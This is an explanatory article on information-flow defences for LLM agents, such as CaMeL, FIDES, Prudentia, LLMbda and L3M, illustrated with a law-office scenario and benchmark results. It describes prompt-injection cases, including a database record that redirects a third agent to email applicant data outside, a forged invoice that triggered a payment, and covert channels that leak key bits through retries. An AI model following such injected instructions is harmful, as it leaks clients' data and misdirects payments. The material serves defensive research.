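
1. **Labeling.** A wrapper around each tool labels the data that the tool returns.
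2. **Spreading.** The model's output receives the strictest combination of the labels on its input. It is untrusted if any of the input was untrusted, and only people who may read all the input may read it. The host has to assume that any part of the input affected the output.
3. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the host compares the labels with the tool's policy.
4. **Release.** If the check fails, the host blocks the call unless a person or a narrow rule permits an exception.

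Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A trusted-action policy permits a call only if no untrusted data influenced it, and a permitted-flow policy lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Emailing the summary to the supplier would violate the permitted-flow policy, because the supplier is not allowed to read the memo. Emailing it to the client would satisfy that policy but violate the trusted-action policy, because hidden text in the contract could have prompted the email.

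The office could require an outgoing message to satisfy both policies or only one. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, require only one, which would allow the email to the client. They reason that a release in a trusted context is probably intentional.

That assumption would fail for the published key. If the host trusted the developer's requests and files, the upload would satisfy the trusted-action policy, even though the developer never meant to publish the key. To prevent the leak, the host would also have to enforce the permitted-flow policy, keep the label on the copied file, and check the labels of all files in an upload.

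### Separating planning from reading

A trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call, such as paying a bill, once the model has read the supplier's contract. The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this by using two models. A planning model chooses the tool calls but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. It would handle a request to email the client a contract's renewal date like this:

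1. The planning model sees the lawyer's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. The program opens the contract, has the quarantined model find the date and emails the result to the client.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the contract in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. The quarantined model extracts the date. The interpreter stores it with tags that, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, record its sources and permitted readers.
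4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy function, which examines the call and the tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

Hidden text in the contract could make the date wrong, but it could not add a tool call to the program or change the recipient.

The planning model has to prepare for every outcome without seeing the data, which is manageable for office tasks but harder when an agent operates a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for computer use averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks and prompt injections.

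FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It hides data from the planning model only if the data would tighten the labels on the model's context. The planning model can open a hidden variable, but the stricter labels then apply to everything it does next. It can also have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the contract renews automatically. The answer carries only one bit, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it.

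### When one agent calls another

CaMeL's protection can fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL-protected agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first two agents handled the record as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

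Multi-CaMeL defends against attacks by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The basic planner in the table puts all tool results directly into the model's context. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged not to be real successes, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

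| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks whichever planner the agent used. Hiding data mainly let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1. Newer models would probably complete more tasks.

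The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A law office has no list of the attacks it will face, and any field it wrongly marks as trusted would bypass the checks.

CaMeL also blocks attacks but completes fewer tasks as a result. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the banking tasks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems, but they show a trade-off in the same direction.

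### Releasing data on purpose

Some useful tasks require exceptions to the rules. The lawyer may want the agent to follow a checklist that a client emailed, or to tell the supplier one fact from the memo. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two established kinds of exception. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data.

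Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planning model knows the labels and policies. If the client's checklist has ten steps that each need a trusted context, the lawyer can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. The lawyer then has to read the checklist carefully, because the agent may act on any instruction in it.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions overall. Prudentia has no general option to declassify data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. Instead, it asks a human to approve the specific tool call. For example, a lawyer might let a supplier learn a client's preferred delivery date but not the highest price the client would pay, even if both are in the same memo.

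### What LLMbda proves

The guarantees described so far depend on software that tracks labels correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One gap arises when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the client would refuse to pay $1 million. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program makes the change. If the client would pay, the program skips the change and the variable stays public. A later instruction to email the supplier if the variable is "yes" then passes the check, and the email reveals that the client would pay.

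Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such leaks. A program in LLMbda can query a model, start a separate conversation and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and the interpreter updates the labels at each step. The researchers proved that every program in the language has a property called noninterference, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

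Noninterference means that secrets cannot affect public results. If the agent runs twice with the same request but a different highest price in the memo, whatever the supplier is allowed to see should be the same both times. Because a model's output is partly random, the theorem compares probabilities instead of single results. The theorem also covers integrity, meaning that untrusted data cannot affect trusted results.

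The theorem is termination-insensitive, which means that a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. Suppose the agent normally replies to the supplier every day, but a policy check stops the program whenever the client's highest price is above $1 million. The supplier learns one bit from the missing reply. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, because nobody intended a missing reply to carry information. Under the theorem, the two sets of public results differ by at most the average probability that a run fails to finish, so they don't differ if every run finishes.

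An attacker who can repeat the run can collect more bits. CaMeL retries failed programs in an ordinary Python loop outside its label tracking, so a malicious program could use each failure to reveal another bit. At one bit per attempt, a 256-bit key would leak in 256 attempts. LLMbda runs the retry loop inside its own language, where the labels from a failed attempt carry over to the next.

These labels would soon block the agent, so Randori, Garby and colleagues' agent, first debugs its program on artificial data. It completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Randori had endorsed the file, so the labels no longer prevented the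 payment. A forged invoice could deceive the law office's agent in the same way.

LLMbda also proves that endorsing untrusted data cannot release secrets. But the office still has to label its sources correctly and put checks on its tools. The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, whereas a real agent contacts outside services.

### A reader that can return only three words

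Endorsement is safer when the untrusted data can take only a few values. L3M, an agent runtime developed by Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon, applies this idea to hostile web pages. Suppose the law office wants to know whether a supplier's website announces a price increase:

1. A fixed program downloads the page and starts a separate model that has no access to the office's files or the network.
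2. The program gives this model the page and asks whether it announces a price increase.
3. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It converts any other answer, a failure or a timeout to "unclear".
4. The main agent receives that one word, and the program discards the reader.

A malicious page can take over the reader, but the reader has no authority to misuse. The page can only influence which of three words reaches the main agent. That conveys at most log2(3), or about 1.58, bits per call, assuming the timing of the call and any failures reveal nothing more.

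Lampson's limit instead restricts how much private data can leave. Eisenach and colleagues describe a similar limit for a pair of agents. One reads private files but has no network access, and the other searches the web but cannot read the files. If the first agent can send the second only messages padded to k bytes, each message can release at most 8k bits. This limit holds only if the number and timing of messages reveal nothing else, and L3M does not yet limit the total released across messages.

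| Channel | Direction | Bits per call | Bits in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word answer from the reader | Inward | 1.58 | 158 |
| Fee calculated by the host | Outward | 0 | 0 |
| Fee in four price bands | Outward | 2 | 200 |
| Fee in whole cents, up to $10.23 | Outward | 10 | 1,000 |
| Question padded to 100 bytes | Outward | 800 | 80,000 |

The information that reaches outsiders accumulates across calls. Over 100 calls, the fee in whole cents could leak three 256-bit keys and most of a fourth. If the answer, which is one of three words, went to an outsider instead, it could leak one such key in 162 calls.

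Bits sent inward are harder to use to cause harm. In 100 calls, the page could send 158 bits, enough to encode about 20 characters, but the main agent would have no reason to decode the answers into an instruction. Even one answer can do damage, though, because the office may miss a price increase if the page makes the reader answer "no". The office should therefore also limit what the agent may do based on a single answer.

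### Labels that spread to everything

Labels can only become stricter as the agent works, unless someone releases the data. This can cause a problem called label creep. For example, after reading contracts from several clients, the agent may be unable to send anything to any of them.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents to test whether a better arrangement of the agents could prevent it. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some. In teams of five given a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, routing messages through a central coordinator instead of connecting agents directly raised this share by about 5 percentage points.

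Using more agents reduced the spread, but in densely connected teams the number of connections to monitor grew with the square of the team's size. Assigning sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. The law office could similarly use a separate agent for each client. But even the ideal arrangement did not eliminate label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need ways to release data.

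*Sightline* (2026) tries to identify which inputs actually affected each tool call and keeps only their labels. With one small model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and had an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Relaxing labels this way replaces a firm rule with an estimate, and a missed label could leak a client's price.

Influence is hard to estimate because text can have an effect without being copied. The system in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) also tracks rewording, influence on decisions, and data that persists in an agent's memory between sessions. It detects these flows better than FIDES does. It works offline, though, so the office can use it to investigate a leak but not to block one.

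*APPA* (2026) aims to keep the agent working after a policy check fails. APPA reads untrusted data in a separate branch of the agent that can return only results in a limited form, much like L3M's reader.

### Policies and timing

Someone has to decide who may read each document and which tools need a trusted context. In CaMeL, that person also has to write these decisions as Python functions. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, such as requiring a lawyer's approval before any email to a supplier. This allows more precise policies, but the office still has to think of the rules.

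*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) sorts destinations into trusted, untrusted and unknown. Its system allows calls to trusted destinations and blocks calls to untrusted ones. For an unknown destination, a separate model may compare the message with the private records the agent has read. This means the office has to write fewer rules in advance, but the model becomes part of the trusted computing base and may misclassify a message.

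Even a complete policy leaves some channels open. Costa and colleagues exclude the order and timing of tool calls and the length of network packets from FIDES's guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies side channels as a gap in CaMeL and leaves constant-time execution to future work.

Such a leak can arise in ordinary use. For example, the agent might look up an exchange rate only when a contract is in a foreign currency. The request contains no contract text, but the website's operator can infer from its arrival that the contract is in a foreign currency. The office could close this channel by requesting the same rates at a fixed time every day, whether or not a contract needs them.
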